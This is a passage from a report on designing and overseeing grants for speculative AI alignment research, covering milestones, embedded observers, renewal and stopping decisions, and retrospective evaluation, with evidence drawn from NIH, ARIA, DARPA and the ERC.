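A milestone for uncertain work should commit a team to answering a question, not to getting a particular result. The National Academies trace this advice to the economist Richard Nelson, writing in 1962. Suppose the milestone is "Show that our detector catches cheating in three models." A team that discovers that the detector fails has missed it. The team could meet "Find out whether our detector catches cheating in three models that we did not use to build it" with either answer, as long as the experiment was good enough to tell which was right.

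This removes the penalty for bad news, but it can make a milestone too easy to meet, since people learn something from almost any activity. The milestone should therefore specify what evidence the team will produce and who will check it. For the detector, the team could name in advance the three models and the error rate it would count as failure, and give its code to an outside researcher who can rerun the test.

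Targets for results still work well where the team mostly controls the outcome. If a grant pays for a software tool, the funder can reasonably ask for a working version by June that someone outside the team has managed to install. It should be more cautious about asking for widespread adoption. ARPA-E has teams write milestones for bringing their technology to market. The National Academies warned that these could burden early-stage projects with attracting investors before anyone knew whether the technology worked, and suggested making full market plans optional. Similarly, an alignment theorist who has promised that a leading AI company will adopt a method within a year could end up promoting an idea that may be wrong.

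Most milestones should only prompt a conversation. The funder should save go/no-go milestones for the one or two points at which it has a real decision to make, because each additional one increases the chance of stopping a project that would have succeeded. Suppose that 90% of the projects that would eventually succeed meet the target at each go/no-go point, and that the misses are independent. With four such points, the funder keeps 66% of its future successes (0.9<sup>4</sup>). With eight, one for every quarter of a two-year grant, it keeps only 43%. To keep 90% across eight points, the funder would have to set targets that almost 99% of these projects meet each time.

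After Tony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, he made more use of go/no-go milestones with deadlines and ended projects that missed them, according to Azoulay and colleagues. The share of the agency's funding that went to academic researchers fell by half, although its total funding stayed constant. Tether was also moving the agency towards work with nearer military uses, so the milestones may not have caused the fall. Still, similar milestones might deter university mathematicians whom a funder hopes to attract.

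The agreement also needs a procedure for changing milestones, or a team may keep working towards a target that it knows is pointless. A short one is enough:

- Either side can propose a change at any time, in a dated note that gives the old milestone, the new one and the reason.
- The funder replies within two weeks, and if it doesn't, the change takes effect.
- Payments continue while the two sides discuss it.
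- To change a go/no-go milestone, the team must ask before the due date, and an outside specialist must agree that the reason comes from the research.
- The funder keeps every note, including those for small changes to targets and dates.

A record of why teams changed their milestones would have made the National Academies' work easier. With that record, a funder can see whether a team changed its milestone because it disproved something or because it fell behind. The funder should not treat a large number of changes as bad in itself, since a team that is learning quickly may need several.

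ARPA-E's directors sometimes made milestones harder after a team met one early. Funders should be careful about doing this. If early success brings a harder target and no reward, a team does better to hold back a result until its due date. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it has long been a problem in factories with production quotas. To encourage a team that is ahead, a funder can offer more money or time along with the harder target, and let the team refuse.

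### Rewriting a bad milestone

The two mathematicians who are looking for conditions that guarantee honest AI systems might put this in their application:

> By month 12, prove that systems trained under our conditions are honest, and submit two papers to leading conferences.

The first half of the milestone requires the pair to prove a theorem by a fixed date, although the theorem may be false. If they find a counterexample in month five, they will miss the milestone despite having learned something valuable. They could meet the second half by submitting two minor papers without making progress on the question. Together, the two halves encourage the pair to weaken their conditions until they can prove something publishable. The milestone also doesn't specify what the funder will do if they miss it.

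The table shows a better version.

| Part of the milestone | New wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a system meet our conditions during training and still lie once it is in use? |
| Simplest case | Systems that have no memory of earlier conversations |
| What we will deliver by month 9 | A proof that such a system cannot lie, an example of one that does, or an account of our two most serious attempts at each, with the exact step where they fail |
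| Exit criterion | A mathematician whom both sides have named in advance confirms that the argument is correct, or that the failed attempts were serious ones |
| What happens next | After a proof, we add memory. After a counterexample, we change or abandon the conditions. If we have neither, we discuss a narrower question with the funder. |
| Effect on payment | None, provided that we send the document |

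The pair can now meet the milestone whether their idea is right or wrong. The outside mathematician's task might take two or three days and doesn't involve deciding whether the research will matter for AI safety. The pair can still publish, but they have no reason to write a minor paper just to satisfy the funder.

If the funder also needs a go/no-go milestone, it could require the pair, at month 12, to state their problem precisely enough for the outside mathematician to explain it back to them correctly. Nearly every project that will succeed should have a precise question after a year, so the test would rarely stop one of these, although the funder would still pay for some projects that fail.

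The weak point of the new version is the account of failed attempts, which a pair who had done little could put together in the last fortnight. The outside mathematician should catch the laziest cases but will sometimes be fooled. The funder can accept such an account once without concern, because a first year's work is often not enough to solve a hard problem. If the next milestone also ends with neither a proof nor a counterexample, the funder should ask the mathematician to spend a day with the pair to go through their notes and work out whether a smaller question would be easier to answer.

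## Embedded observation

Embedded observation makes direct contact with a team's work a regular part of the grant. A mathematician who spends a day going through the team's notes will learn things that aren't in any milestone report.

### From a monthly call to a place in the team

The lightest form is a regular technical call where the team explains what it is trying and a specialist asks questions. The Alignment Project's Research Sponsors, who judge the quality of first-round applications and help shortlisted applicants refine their plans, work roughly like this. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), once a project starts they may arrange meetings to review progress and discuss findings, but they make no mandatory lab visits.

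AISI keeps sponsors off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

Funders can observe more closely if they have access to the team's notebooks, code and experiment logs. An observer can then see, for example, the forty failed runs behind one good chart. This takes little of the team's time because nobody has to prepare anything, but researchers who know that a funder reads their notebook may start keeping a separate, private one.

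A research manager who meets researchers every week can observe their work even more closely, and alignment fellowships already employ such managers. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a job advertisement from a research group that studies AI governance, describes a manager who meets each of 10 to 15 fellows weekly and makes sure they set clear goals and timelines. The fellows' supervisors give most of the feedback on the research. At an hour per fellow, the meetings alone would take 10 to 15 hours a week. MATS's *Research Manager* says managers in its training programme may also comment on papers or join the research team in a supporting role.

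These managers work for the fellowship, not for the donors who pay for it. But the fellowship also controls things that fellows want, such as places in a programme extension. According to MATS's *Extension Program Manager*, recent extensions have taken 70 to 80 of the strongest fellows. A fellow who hopes for a place may hesitate to tell a manager that a project is failing, even if the manager has no say in who is chosen.

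In the closest form of embedded observation, a scientist on the funder's payroll works in the team and attends its meetings. This seems to be rare in alignment research. Even ARPA-E's directors, who can rewrite a project's goals, normally review progress with a team only once a quarter.

### What an observer sees

A report usually describes only the attempt the team kept. An observer also sees the abandoned ones, and can tell whether the team dropped an idea because it found a counterexample or because the next step looked difficult.

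An observer can also see how the team reacts to a bad result before deciding how to describe it. An observer may also notice that nobody believes in the plan any more. The two mathematicians studying honest AI systems might still be proving lemmas for their original theorem because the grant agreement mentions it, while all their lively conversations are about something else. The observer can ask what they would work on if they had a month free of obligations.

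A factory study shows how much a report can leave out. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein placed three students on the assembly lines of a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where almost everyone took them for ordinary workers. Each line had a whiteboard showing its hourly output. One student noticed that the figures always matched the target exactly, because the man who kept the count wrote 240 every hour without looking at the computer. Another counted 17 people at 13 stations meant for one worker each. When important visitors came, supervisors led the extra workers away.

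The students saw this because the other workers took them for colleagues. A funder should not place undercover observers in a research team, so its observer will see less than the students did.

### What visits did for start-ups

In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016) asked whether investors improve the companies they fund or only pick good ones. To find out, they used new airline routes that made it easier for investors to visit companies they already funded. In 1988, for example, Delta began direct flights between Boston and Salt Lake City, which helped an investment firm near Boston visit a drug company it funded in Utah. Comparing companies that investors visit often with those they visit rarely would not have answered the question, because investors may spend more time on companies that are already promising.

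Between 1977 and 2006, new routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of investors and companies by an average of 126 minutes. The study compared changes in these companies with changes in others over the same period, and adjusted for local booms at both ends of the route. After a new route opened, companies produced 3.1% more patents, and their patents received 5.8% more citations each. A company's chance of going public in a given year rose by 1.0 percentage points, and its chance of either going public or selling for more than $25 million rose by 1.4 points.

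Most of the improvement appeared between 12 and 24 months after the route opened. The improvement came from easier travel for lead investors, who do most of the monitoring, while easier travel for other investors had almost no effect. This difference makes it less likely that companies gained simply from better access to another city. The effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies.

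Shai Bernstein and colleagues could not observe the visits, but they surveyed 306 investors, and 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies. Respondents visited each company about ten times a year on average, with a median of six. A rough calculation in the study suggests that the benefit was too small to justify expensive ways of getting more contact, such as hiring another partner, before the route opened.

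### What privacy did for factory workers

Ethan Bernstein later returned to the Chinese factory to run an experiment. He had planned to make the work more visible, but a worker told one of his students that workers could be much more productive behind curtains, so he tried that instead. He put curtains around two randomly chosen production lines. Each line had a day and a night shift, so four groups worked behind curtains and 28 worked in the open.

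Over the next five months, average output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines fell from 219 to 218. By this comparison, the curtains added about 25 units an hour, or 12%. Hour-by-hour estimates that adjust for lasting differences between lines show a gain of about 7%. Only two lines had curtains, so some of the gain could have come from other changes on those lines.

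The workers earned a flat rate, so they had no financial reason to produce more. They said that they could now fix small problems themselves, try new methods before having to defend them, and stop pretending to follow slower official procedures. In the first week, the students recorded 16 innovations that workers were trying.

### Why the results differ and how far they apply

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because neither compared observation with no observation. Investors visited their companies every month or two. In the factory, managers, engineers, auditors and customers could watch the workers all day. Managers could still enter after the curtains went up, but they came less often, and one worker said that they now usually had a good reason. Computers still counted the output, and analysts noticed the improvement within about a month. A funder could reasonably take both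 studies as support for occasional, purposeful visits.

Lead investors bring advice and make money if the company succeeds, whereas the people who walked past the factory lines often checked whether workers were following written procedures, some of which were worse than the workers' own methods. An alignment funder's observer could take either role. One who knows the field may spot a flawed definition, while one who knows only the grant agreement will probably ask why the team has departed from the plan.

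Like speculative research, start-ups are uncertain and can take years to succeed. But founders and investors can agree that a profitable sale is a success, while a theorist and a funder may disagree about whether a new definition is progress. Some of the extra patents may have been filed for show, since patents are easy to count, but the rise in citations per patent makes it less likely that this explains the whole increase.

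The factory is a weaker guide because its managers could leave workers alone and still count what they produced. A funder who leaves a theorist alone loses more information and may see nothing for a year. The finding most likely to apply to research is that skilled people hide good unofficial methods from observers who might object. Prat's model predicts something similar for experts who want to appear capable.

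No study appears to compare alignment teams that had an embedded observer with similar teams that did not. MATS says that fellows typically finish its extension with at least one publication at a major machine learning conference. But it chooses strong fellows and also gives them mentors, computing power and a stipend, so their publication record is little evidence of the effect of research managers. A proper experiment would be difficult. If observers raised the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 20%, a funder would need about 200 projects with observers and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the Alignment Project's first round had 60 projects.

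The start-up results can still give a rough sense of scale. Take the earlier project with a 10% chance of success, whose second half takes one researcher a year, or 1 unit. Suppose an observer raises its chance of success from 10% to 10.31%, the same 3.1% increase that new routes produced in patents. If success is worth 20 units, this adds 0.062 units, or about 14 working days. An observer who spends half a day a week on the project for 44 weeks uses 22 days, which is more than the help is worth. If success is worth 100 units, the help is worth about 68 days.

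A large prize therefore strengthens the case for an adviser, although it weakened the case for a stop-or-continue check. It also increases the harm a bad adviser can do. If the observer lowered the chance of success by 3.1%, the funder would lose those 68 days as well as the observer's time.

### The cost of knowing too much

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make a decision from real control over it. A funder may have the right to choose a project's direction, but if it knows little about the options, it will accept what the researcher proposes. A well-informed funder can overrule the researcher, and researchers who expect this have less reason to spend months looking for a good direction.

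In the model, *E* is the chance that the funder learns enough to choose for itself. If it does not, the researcher can pursue their own favourite direction, which is worth *b* to them. The researcher therefore puts effort into the search until

(1 − *E*)*b* = the cost of slightly raising the chance of finding a direction.

As *E* rises, the left side shrinks and the researcher makes less effort.

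Here is an invented example. The best direction for the funder is worth 1 unit, and the researcher's favourite is worth 0.8 units to the funder on average. Left alone, the researcher finds a direction 90% of the time, so the funder gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 units. Now suppose an observer gives the funder a 20% chance of knowing the best direction, and the researcher's chance of finding one falls by a fifth, to 72%. The funder gets

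0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66.

The funder has learned more but is worse off, even before paying the observer. If the researcher's effort kept falling in the same way, the funder would need to know the best direction more than 61% of the time to do better than with no observer.

The answer changes if the researcher needs more help. If the researcher would find a direction only half the time when left alone, the same observer raises the funder's benefit from 0.40 to about 0.46 units. A funder therefore has more reason to let an observer steer a beginner than to let one steer an experienced theorist.

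Aghion and Tirole contrast this with checks for behaviour that both sides already know is wrong, such as embezzlement, where closer monitoring makes people behave better. A funder can therefore safely examine the accounts closely while leaving the choice of lemma to the researcher. Busy observers may also have an advantage in their model, because a superior with many subordinates cannot learn enough to overrule them often. A research manager with 15 fellows is in that position, unlike a scientist who works full-time with one team.

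Researchers may also tell an informed funder less. In the model, if the two sides' aims differ enough, researchers withhold information that would help the funder overrule them. But researchers who have the final say benefit from a better-informed funder, who can suggest a direction when they have none. Giving a team control over its research may therefore make it more candid, if sharing information takes little effort.

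Agencies that follow the DARPA model deliberately give researchers less freedom. Azoulay and colleagues argue that programme directors do much of the exploring instead, by designing programmes and choosing projects. Like milestones, this approach suits energy hardware better than alignment theory.

Close knowledge can also make a funder too lenient. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that an employer who can learn about a worker's performance more easily may find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the worker's incentives. Suppose a funder has said it will stop any project that misses a go/no-go milestone. A distant funder sees the miss and stops the project, while a funder with an observer learns that an excellent theorist was ill for three months and continues the funding. This may be the right decision for that project, but other teams will learn that the funder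 accepts excuses.

For speculative research, this leniency may do more good than harm, because a funder who can tell a delay caused by illness from a dead end in the research will stop fewer projects by mistake. Overruling the researchers seems the greater danger, because many high-variance projects depend on someone pursuing an idea that looks wrong to informed people.

### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to keep the adviser out of funding decisions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this when it makes an award, but its rules are less clear about what happens later. If a team can't complete its project, AISI may end the funding or ask for a partial refund after a formal review. In its answer on this, AISI does not say whether the sponsor takes part in the review. A sentence in the grant agreement could settle this before the team has anything to hide.

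Advising a project does not always have to be separate from deciding whether to renew its funding. In venture capital, lead investors both advise companies and help decide whether to give them more money. Separating the roles also means the funder loses the opinion of the person who knows the project best. If teams could choose whether the adviser speaks at renewal, those with good news would say yes, and the funder would soon treat silence as bad news. The adviser should therefore give an opinion on every project or on none. If advisers give no opinions, the funder can ask another specialist to read the work.

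The funder, team and adviser should also agree in writing what the adviser may pass on. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| What the adviser learns | Who may hear it |
|---|---|
| Someone is misusing the money or putting people at risk | The funder, immediately |
| The team needs more computing power or an introduction | The funder, if the team agrees |
| An attempt has failed, or the team doubts its plan | Nobody outside the team, unless the team reports it |
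| A lesson could help other projects | Other advisers, without details that identify the team |

The last rule is easier to follow in a large programme. *About my Job*, an account by a senior research manager at MATS, describes weekly meetings where managers discuss difficult situations in anonymised form. Ethan Bernstein could protect individual workers because the site had 65,000 employees. A funder with six theory grants can't disguise whose proof has failed, so the adviser should ask the team before mentioning the failure.

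A time limit helps to keep the adviser independent. DARPA and ARPA-E usually employ programme managers for three to five years, and the turnover brings in new ideas. An adviser to a single team should probably move on sooner, perhaps after 12 to 18 months, before they adopt the team's assumptions. Changing advisers too often would waste time, because each new one has to learn the subject. An adviser who does enough research to become a co-author, as at least one research manager has, should stop being an observer of that project.

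The team's unpublished results also need protection. In a small field, the adviser may be working on a competing idea or know someone who is. The agreement should require the adviser to disclose such conflicts, forbid them to use or share the team's ideas without permission, and end their access to code and notebooks when their term ends. If a result might help someone build a more dangerous system, the team and funder should name the people who may read it.

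Finally, the team needs a way to object. AISI gives applicants an email address for concerns about their sponsor, but a team that depends on the funder may not want to complain in writing. It would be better to let every team change its adviser once without giving a reason. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's later review of research on observation at work, finds that managers see observation almost entirely from the observer's side. A funder could have an outsider ask several teams each year what they avoid saying in front of their advisers, and report only the answers that more than one team gives.

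## Deciding to renew, redirect or stop a project

Even a team that trusts its adviser knows that its grant will run out. The renewal decision probably shapes the team's work more than any report does, because researchers choose problems with it in mind. When the two mathematicians studying honest AI systems pick a problem in month three, they may already be wondering how it will look when the funder considers renewal in month twenty.

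Most of the evidence comes from academic biomedicine, where losing a grant can mean laying off staff or closing a laboratory. A lost grant is also hard to replace. In 2015 NIH funded 34.5% of applications to renew a standard research grant, but only 16.1% of applications for a new one. Grant holders therefore have a strong reason to do work that reviewers will want to keep funding.

### Risk and renewal at NIH

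Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of these grants between 1980 and 2015, where a cycle is the period of work funded by one successful application. NIH renewed 45.2% of them. The researchers could not see the proposals, so they judged each project's risk from the papers it produced, and then checked whether NIH had funded another cycle. They used four measures of risk because scientists don't agree on how to define it.

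The first, "extreme tail outcomes", is the gap in citations between a cycle's most-cited and least-cited papers, adjusted for the papers' age. A project with one highly cited paper and one rarely cited paper therefore scores higher than a project with several moderately cited papers.

"Disruption" depends on how later papers cite the work. If they cite it but not the older papers it relied on, it has probably changed the subject's direction. If they cite both, it has probably reinforced what people already thought. A cycle's score is the rank of its most disruptive paper among all biomedical papers from the same year.

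The other two measures use the subject headings that professional indexers attach to each paper. "Pivoting" is the share of heading pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years. "Standing out" is the share of heading pairs that didn't appear in any other project funded that year by the same NIH institute through the same review panel.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth, compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth, compared with the middle | Total gap in renewal rate |
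|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tail outcomes | 5.1 points higher | 4.4 points lower | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | 8.9 points higher | 2.2 points lower | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | 4.1 points higher | 2.8 points lower | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | 2.7 points higher | 1.3 points lower | 4.0 points |

On every measure, more than half of the gap comes from the high renewal rate of the safest projects, and for disruption the share is 80%. A funder that looks for bias only in its rejections could therefore miss most of it, and should also check whether its easiest renewals went to the safest projects.

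A 9.5-point gap in renewal rates matters more over a career than in one decision. On the first measure, the safest tenth had a renewal rate of roughly 51% and the riskiest tenth 42%. If those rates applied at every renewal, a scientist doing the safest work would average about 2.0 funding cycles, counting the first, and one doing the riskiest work about 1.7. With four-year cycles, the difference is more than a year of funding.

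NIH's reviewers did not seem to dislike new ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately, by how recently pairs of subject headings had first appeared together in any paper, and found that more novel projects were renewed more often. Novel work can be fairly safe. The two researchers who proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but they could test the idea with a simple experiment. Telling reviewers to favour novelty may therefore do little to help projects that are likely to fail.

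Another finding from the study is a warning for funders who let teams change direction. Some scientists had proposed a move into new territory in their grant applications, and NIH had approved it. Those who then made the move still had lower renewal rates, and the drop was about as large as for scientists whose proposals had stayed closer to their earlier work.

### How much of the penalty is justified

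Funders may be right to penalize risk somewhat, because scientists may be overconfident about their own projects, and a funder that renewed every bold one would pay for many that never had much chance of success. Azoulay and Greenblatt also mention political pressure for steady successes. That pressure explains NIH's caution better than it justifies it, and private donors to alignment research face less of it.

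One of their two reasons for thinking that NIH's penalty is too large is that it tends to be larger for newer investigators and newer areas of research. Reviewers know least about the potential value of this work, so they have the most to learn from letting it continue. In newer areas, however, the penalty was larger for pivoting and standing out, but there was no clear difference on the other two measures.

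Their other reason comes from the grants that NIH did renew. Patents cited papers from the riskier projects more often than papers from the safer ones, which suggests that risky projects had to be better to win renewal. But adjusting for how much the scientists had published in the previous cycle reversed this result for extreme tail outcomes. The comparison also uses averages, whereas a higher standard would show most clearly among projects that only just won renewal. A few enormous successes could raise the average for risky projects even if reviewers held every project to the same standard.

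Azoulay and Greenblatt report that risk-taking correlated with lower renewal rates, but they do not claim that it caused them. They adjusted for each scientist's age, degree, earlier citations and funding, and for the institution and review panel, but they could not compare the quality of the renewal applications. They also had to infer a project's risk from its results. An uncited paper may come from a bold attempt or from careless work, and projects that produced no papers aren't in the data.

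The data also don't separate scientists whom NIH turned down from those who never applied for a renewal. The researchers think most did apply. But someone who had moved to a new subject might have applied for a new grant instead, and the study would count the old one as not renewed, which could explain part of the renewal gap associated with pivoting.

An alignment funder should take the direction of these results seriously, since it was the same across four quite different measures. The size of the gap is less useful, because NIH uses large panels and has decades of precedent, while a small alignment funder may have one grantmaker deciding whether to renew a project that nobody else is working on.

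### ARIA's change of course

A project can also lose its value for reasons unrelated to the team. In 2025 this happened to part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK research agency ARIA. It aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work, such as in electricity grids, under mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme had three parts: tools for writing and checking the guarantees, machine learning to help AI systems use those tools, and applications.

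ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit for the machine learning work. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set a deadline of 1 October 2025, with the work expected to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled the competition as the deadline approached and publicly explained why in late November.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with David Dalrymple, then the programme director, gives the explanation. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would soon appear in general AI systems anyway. ARIA had not yet chosen a team, so no team had missed a milestone.

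The earlier project had a 10% chance of producing a result worth 20 units, at a remaining cost of 1 unit. Suppose the funder learns that there is a 60% chance that somebody else will produce the same result in time. Success would then add only 40% of that value on average, or 8 units, and the project's expected value falls from 2 units to 0.8. That is less than the remaining cost, so the funder should stop, even though the team is just as likely to succeed as before.

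Dalrymple held this view before he acted on it. He told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably end up choosing nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple recalls that he had not considered this so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

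ARIA deserves credit for acting quickly, since many funders would have read the proposals before rejecting them all. But the decision depended on a chance remark. If someone had asked the same question in July, applicants could have avoided several weeks of work.

Along with the technical abilities, ARIA gave up the kind of organisation its call had required, a nonprofit with strong security and a board committed to serving humanity at large. Progress at AI companies may produce those abilities, but it does not create such a nonprofit.

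The rest of the programme changed in stages. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It wrote that AI progress had disproved its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Teams already working on applications kept their funding until their scheduled end dates, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. Ammann became programme director, and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser.

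In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to the tools. Her second reason for the new plan is that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind such safeguards had become less likely. She also lists questions ARIA expects to revisit, such as whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 and whether to open another call in 2027. The programme ends in December 2027, so it is too early to say whether the new plan was better than the old one.

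### What it cost the applicants

Each application took a lot of work. ARIA asked for 30 to 50 pages, most of them about how the new organisation would run. Applicants also had to show that other donors had promised at least £3.6 million on condition that ARIA made its award. Ideally, applications would include letters from people who had agreed to join the team.

ARIA paid for some of this by funding up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing their proposals. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists two three-month awards from July 2025, of £99,975 and £106,750, probably for this purpose. Five awards of that size would cost a little over £500,000, or about 3% of the £18 million.

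But teams that had received nothing could also apply, and ARIA's account of the change doesn't mention compensating them. Applicants who had secured promises from donors and future colleagues then had to tell them the competition was over, and some of those donors and colleagues may be slower to commit next time.

On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA now warns applicants to its cybersecurity call that it may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early. The warning is honest, but applicants still risk wasting the work of writing a proposal. A funder who expects its plans to change could reduce that risk by asking for two pages first, then inviting a few teams to write full proposals and paying them for that work.

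### Writing down what would change the decision

A funder can avoid relying on a chance remark by deciding in advance what would change its mind. When it makes a grant, it should write a page listing the events that would lead it to renew, redirect or stop the project, and the dates when someone will check for them. The page should cover events outside the project as well as the team's results.

ARIA's call for proposals already contained most of what belongs on such a page. In it, ARIA asked applicants to choose performance measures, test off-the-shelf AI on each, and predict how their own work and general AI progress would change the scores over two years. ARIA could have made a similar forecast and promised to reconsider the award if off-the-shelf models passed a certain score by August.

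For the two mathematicians, the page might look like this:

| What happens | What the funder expects to do |
|---|---|
| They prove their result for the simplest systems | Renew for two years |
| They find a counterexample and can state a better question | Renew for the new question |
| Another team proves the general result first | Offer three months' pay to find a new question |
| AI developers abandon the training method that the pair are studying | Ask an outside specialist whether the theory applies to the new method, and redirect the pair if it doesn't |
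| After two years they still can't state a precise question | Close the grant and pay for an orderly end |

At the start of the project, the funder should give the team a page stating what will count in the decision to renew, redirect or stop it. The funder shouldn't treat the page as binding, because something will happen that nobody foresaw. If it departs from the page, it should write down why, so that it can later check whether it had a good reason or only a change of mood.

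### Judging the team and the question separately

When a grant comes up for renewal, it is easy to confuse whether the team did good work with whether its research question still matters. A likeable, productive team can keep winning renewals for years after its question has become obsolete, and a failed proof can make an important question look hopeless. Before anyone discusses money, the funder should get a written assessment of each, preferably from different people. A specialist who has read the team's failed attempts can judge the work, but judging the question takes someone who follows the wider field, including what AI companies are doing.

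To judge the work, the specialist needs the team's letters, notes and counterexamples as well as its list of papers, because that list can look the same after a bold failure as after a poor idea. It is better to ask whether a very good team, knowing what this one knew at the time, would have done much the same than to ask whether the team succeeded.

If the team did well but the question is no longer important, the funder should offer to redirect the team. The team needs a few paid months to look for a new question, and should be free to conclude that it hasn't found one. The NIH results suggest that approval at the start gives researchers little protection later, so the funder should put in writing that it won't count the change against them at the next renewal. If the question still matters but the work was poor, the funder should look for another team.

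A funder that redirects money does not have to give it to the same people. ARIA moved its £18 million to building tools, which needs different skills from the machine learning it had planned to fund. A team that is excellent at one problem may be an ordinary choice for the next, so the funder should compare the team's new proposal with other uses of the money.

### Letting a reviewer back a minority view

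Reviewers tend to disagree more about risky projects, so it matters how the funder combines their opinions. Suppose four reviewers score two projects out of ten, giving one 6, 6, 6 and 6 and the other 9, 8, 4 and 2. The first project has the higher average, 6 to 5.75. If the funder drops each project's lowest score, the second has the higher average, 7 to 6.

Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest moving from consensus to a system of champions, in which strong support from one reviewer counts for more than a good average. They also argue that a project is more likely to find a champion if every reviewer assesses it fully before the group meets. They cite research suggesting that reviewers lower their scores after a colleague's criticism more readily than they raise them after praise.

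Their own study does not test whether champions choose better projects. A funder who consults enough reviewers will also eventually find one who likes a worthless project. The funder can limit this risk by letting each reviewer save one project per round that the others would drop. With four reviewers, at most four of forty projects would survive this way. Each champion should write down what they expect the project to achieve, and the funder should keep these notes. After several rounds, the funder will have some idea of whose enthusiasm to trust.

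### Paying for an orderly end

A funder that can't match the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's two years of extra support could offer six months' pay to a team whose project is ending. It should decide on renewal about six months before the grant ends, so that a team that will be renewed doesn't spend those months looking for other jobs.

Suppose a funder makes ten two-year grants, each costing £200,000 a year, and closes six of them, giving each team six months' pay. The grants cost £4 million and the closures another £600,000, which would have paid for one and a half more grants. If each project has a 10% chance of success, the promise of closing pay is worth its cost if it encourages teams to choose projects with an 11.5% chance. A lower chance would also justify the cost if the projects were correspondingly more valuable.

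In return, the team should use part of the paid time to write up what failed, hand over its code and data, and tell the funder which researchers might use them. Few people will do this unpaid while they look for work.

A funder that loses interest in a question should let current grants finish where possible, as ARIA did with its applications teams. Ending a grant early is harder on the people involved, and even ARPA-E, which could stop a project at any time, rarely did so. It makes sense to end one early if the team agrees that the work is pointless, if someone has misused the money, or if the remaining cost is large and the reason for the project clearly no longer applies.

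The funder should also explain publicly why each project ended. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks the programme's theory projects as "active" or "closed", but "closed" could describe a project that ran its full term or one that the agency gave up on. A short closing note, which the team can correct before publication, would let future employers and funders see when a project ended because the question changed rather than because the researchers did poor work.

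## Retrospective evaluation of finished grants

A closing note can explain why a project ended, but its author can't yet know whether anyone will use the work. To find out, the funder has to revisit its finished grants some years later. That is too late to change those projects, but it may help the funder choose better ones. The funder needs to wait long enough, sample its old grants fairly, find judges, compare the results with what it originally expected, and decide what to publish.

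The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe, has run the largest evaluation of this kind. Its report *The ERC pioneering years* (2024) covers seven rounds of review between 2015 and 2022. The ERC found no other funder that sends so many projects to independent panels years after they end. The Novo Nordisk Foundation relies mainly on citation data. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, the referee who assessed a proposal also approves its final report if still on the panel, which gives the referee a reason to judge the result favorably.

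### Sampling and waiting

The sample should be random, because staff who choose the grants will tend to remember the successes. The ERC randomly selected about 40% of its completed projects, in proportion to the number in each field and grant type. It left out a few unusual cases, such as projects that had ended unexpectedly early. An alignment funder should include those cases, because its best evidence that it was wrong to stop a project is that the project later succeeded with someone else's money.

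If one grant in a hundred produced nearly all the value, a random sample of 40% of the grants has a 60% chance of missing it. The funder should therefore write about any exceptional result separately, but calculate the success rate of its grants from the random sample alone. A funder with only thirty finished grants can review them all.

The ERC waits two years after a project ends before evaluating it. Its projects typically last five years, so the judges see them about seven years after the ERC chose them. Even then, the judges thought that some projects that looked weak might become important later, such as those that collected archaeological or astronomical data. But a longer wait makes the lessons less useful, because the staff who made the grants may have left and the field may have moved on. A funder could also wait two years, then re-evaluate a handful of grants three years later,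 including some that the judges rated poorly, to see how often the first evaluation was wrong.

It can be hard to identify which results came from a finished grant. The European Research Council's *Annual Report on the ERC activities and achievements in 2025* (2026) describes a check on 12,294 papers that Scopus listed as ERC-funded but that gave no grant number and did not appear in the ERC's own records. Scopus was wrong about 4,111 of them, partly because other organisations use similar initials. Among papers that did give a grant number, the error rate was only 1.6%. A funder can avoid most of this trouble by numbering each grant, asking researchers to cite the number, and asking them for a list of results before the review begins.

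### Choosing the judges

The ERC used 25 panels, matching the fields in which it selects grants, with three or four scientists on each. Most of the scientists had served on its selection panels. At least one member of each panel had not, and had neither held an ERC grant nor applied for one in the previous five years. Nobody could judge a project they had helped select.

Each judge first wrote a separate report on every project assigned to them. The panel then met for a day or two and agreed on a joint report and a grade. The judges had the original project description, the researcher's final report and an analysis of citations. The ERC urged them to concentrate on what the publications contained and to use the citations only as support.

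The European Research Council (2021) describes a round in which 83 panel members and 66 remote reviewers judged 225 projects, nine per panel. At that rate, a small alignment funder could review nine grants with three specialists and a two-day meeting. It may struggle to find three who are neither friends nor rivals of the grantees, so at least one should come from a neighbouring field.

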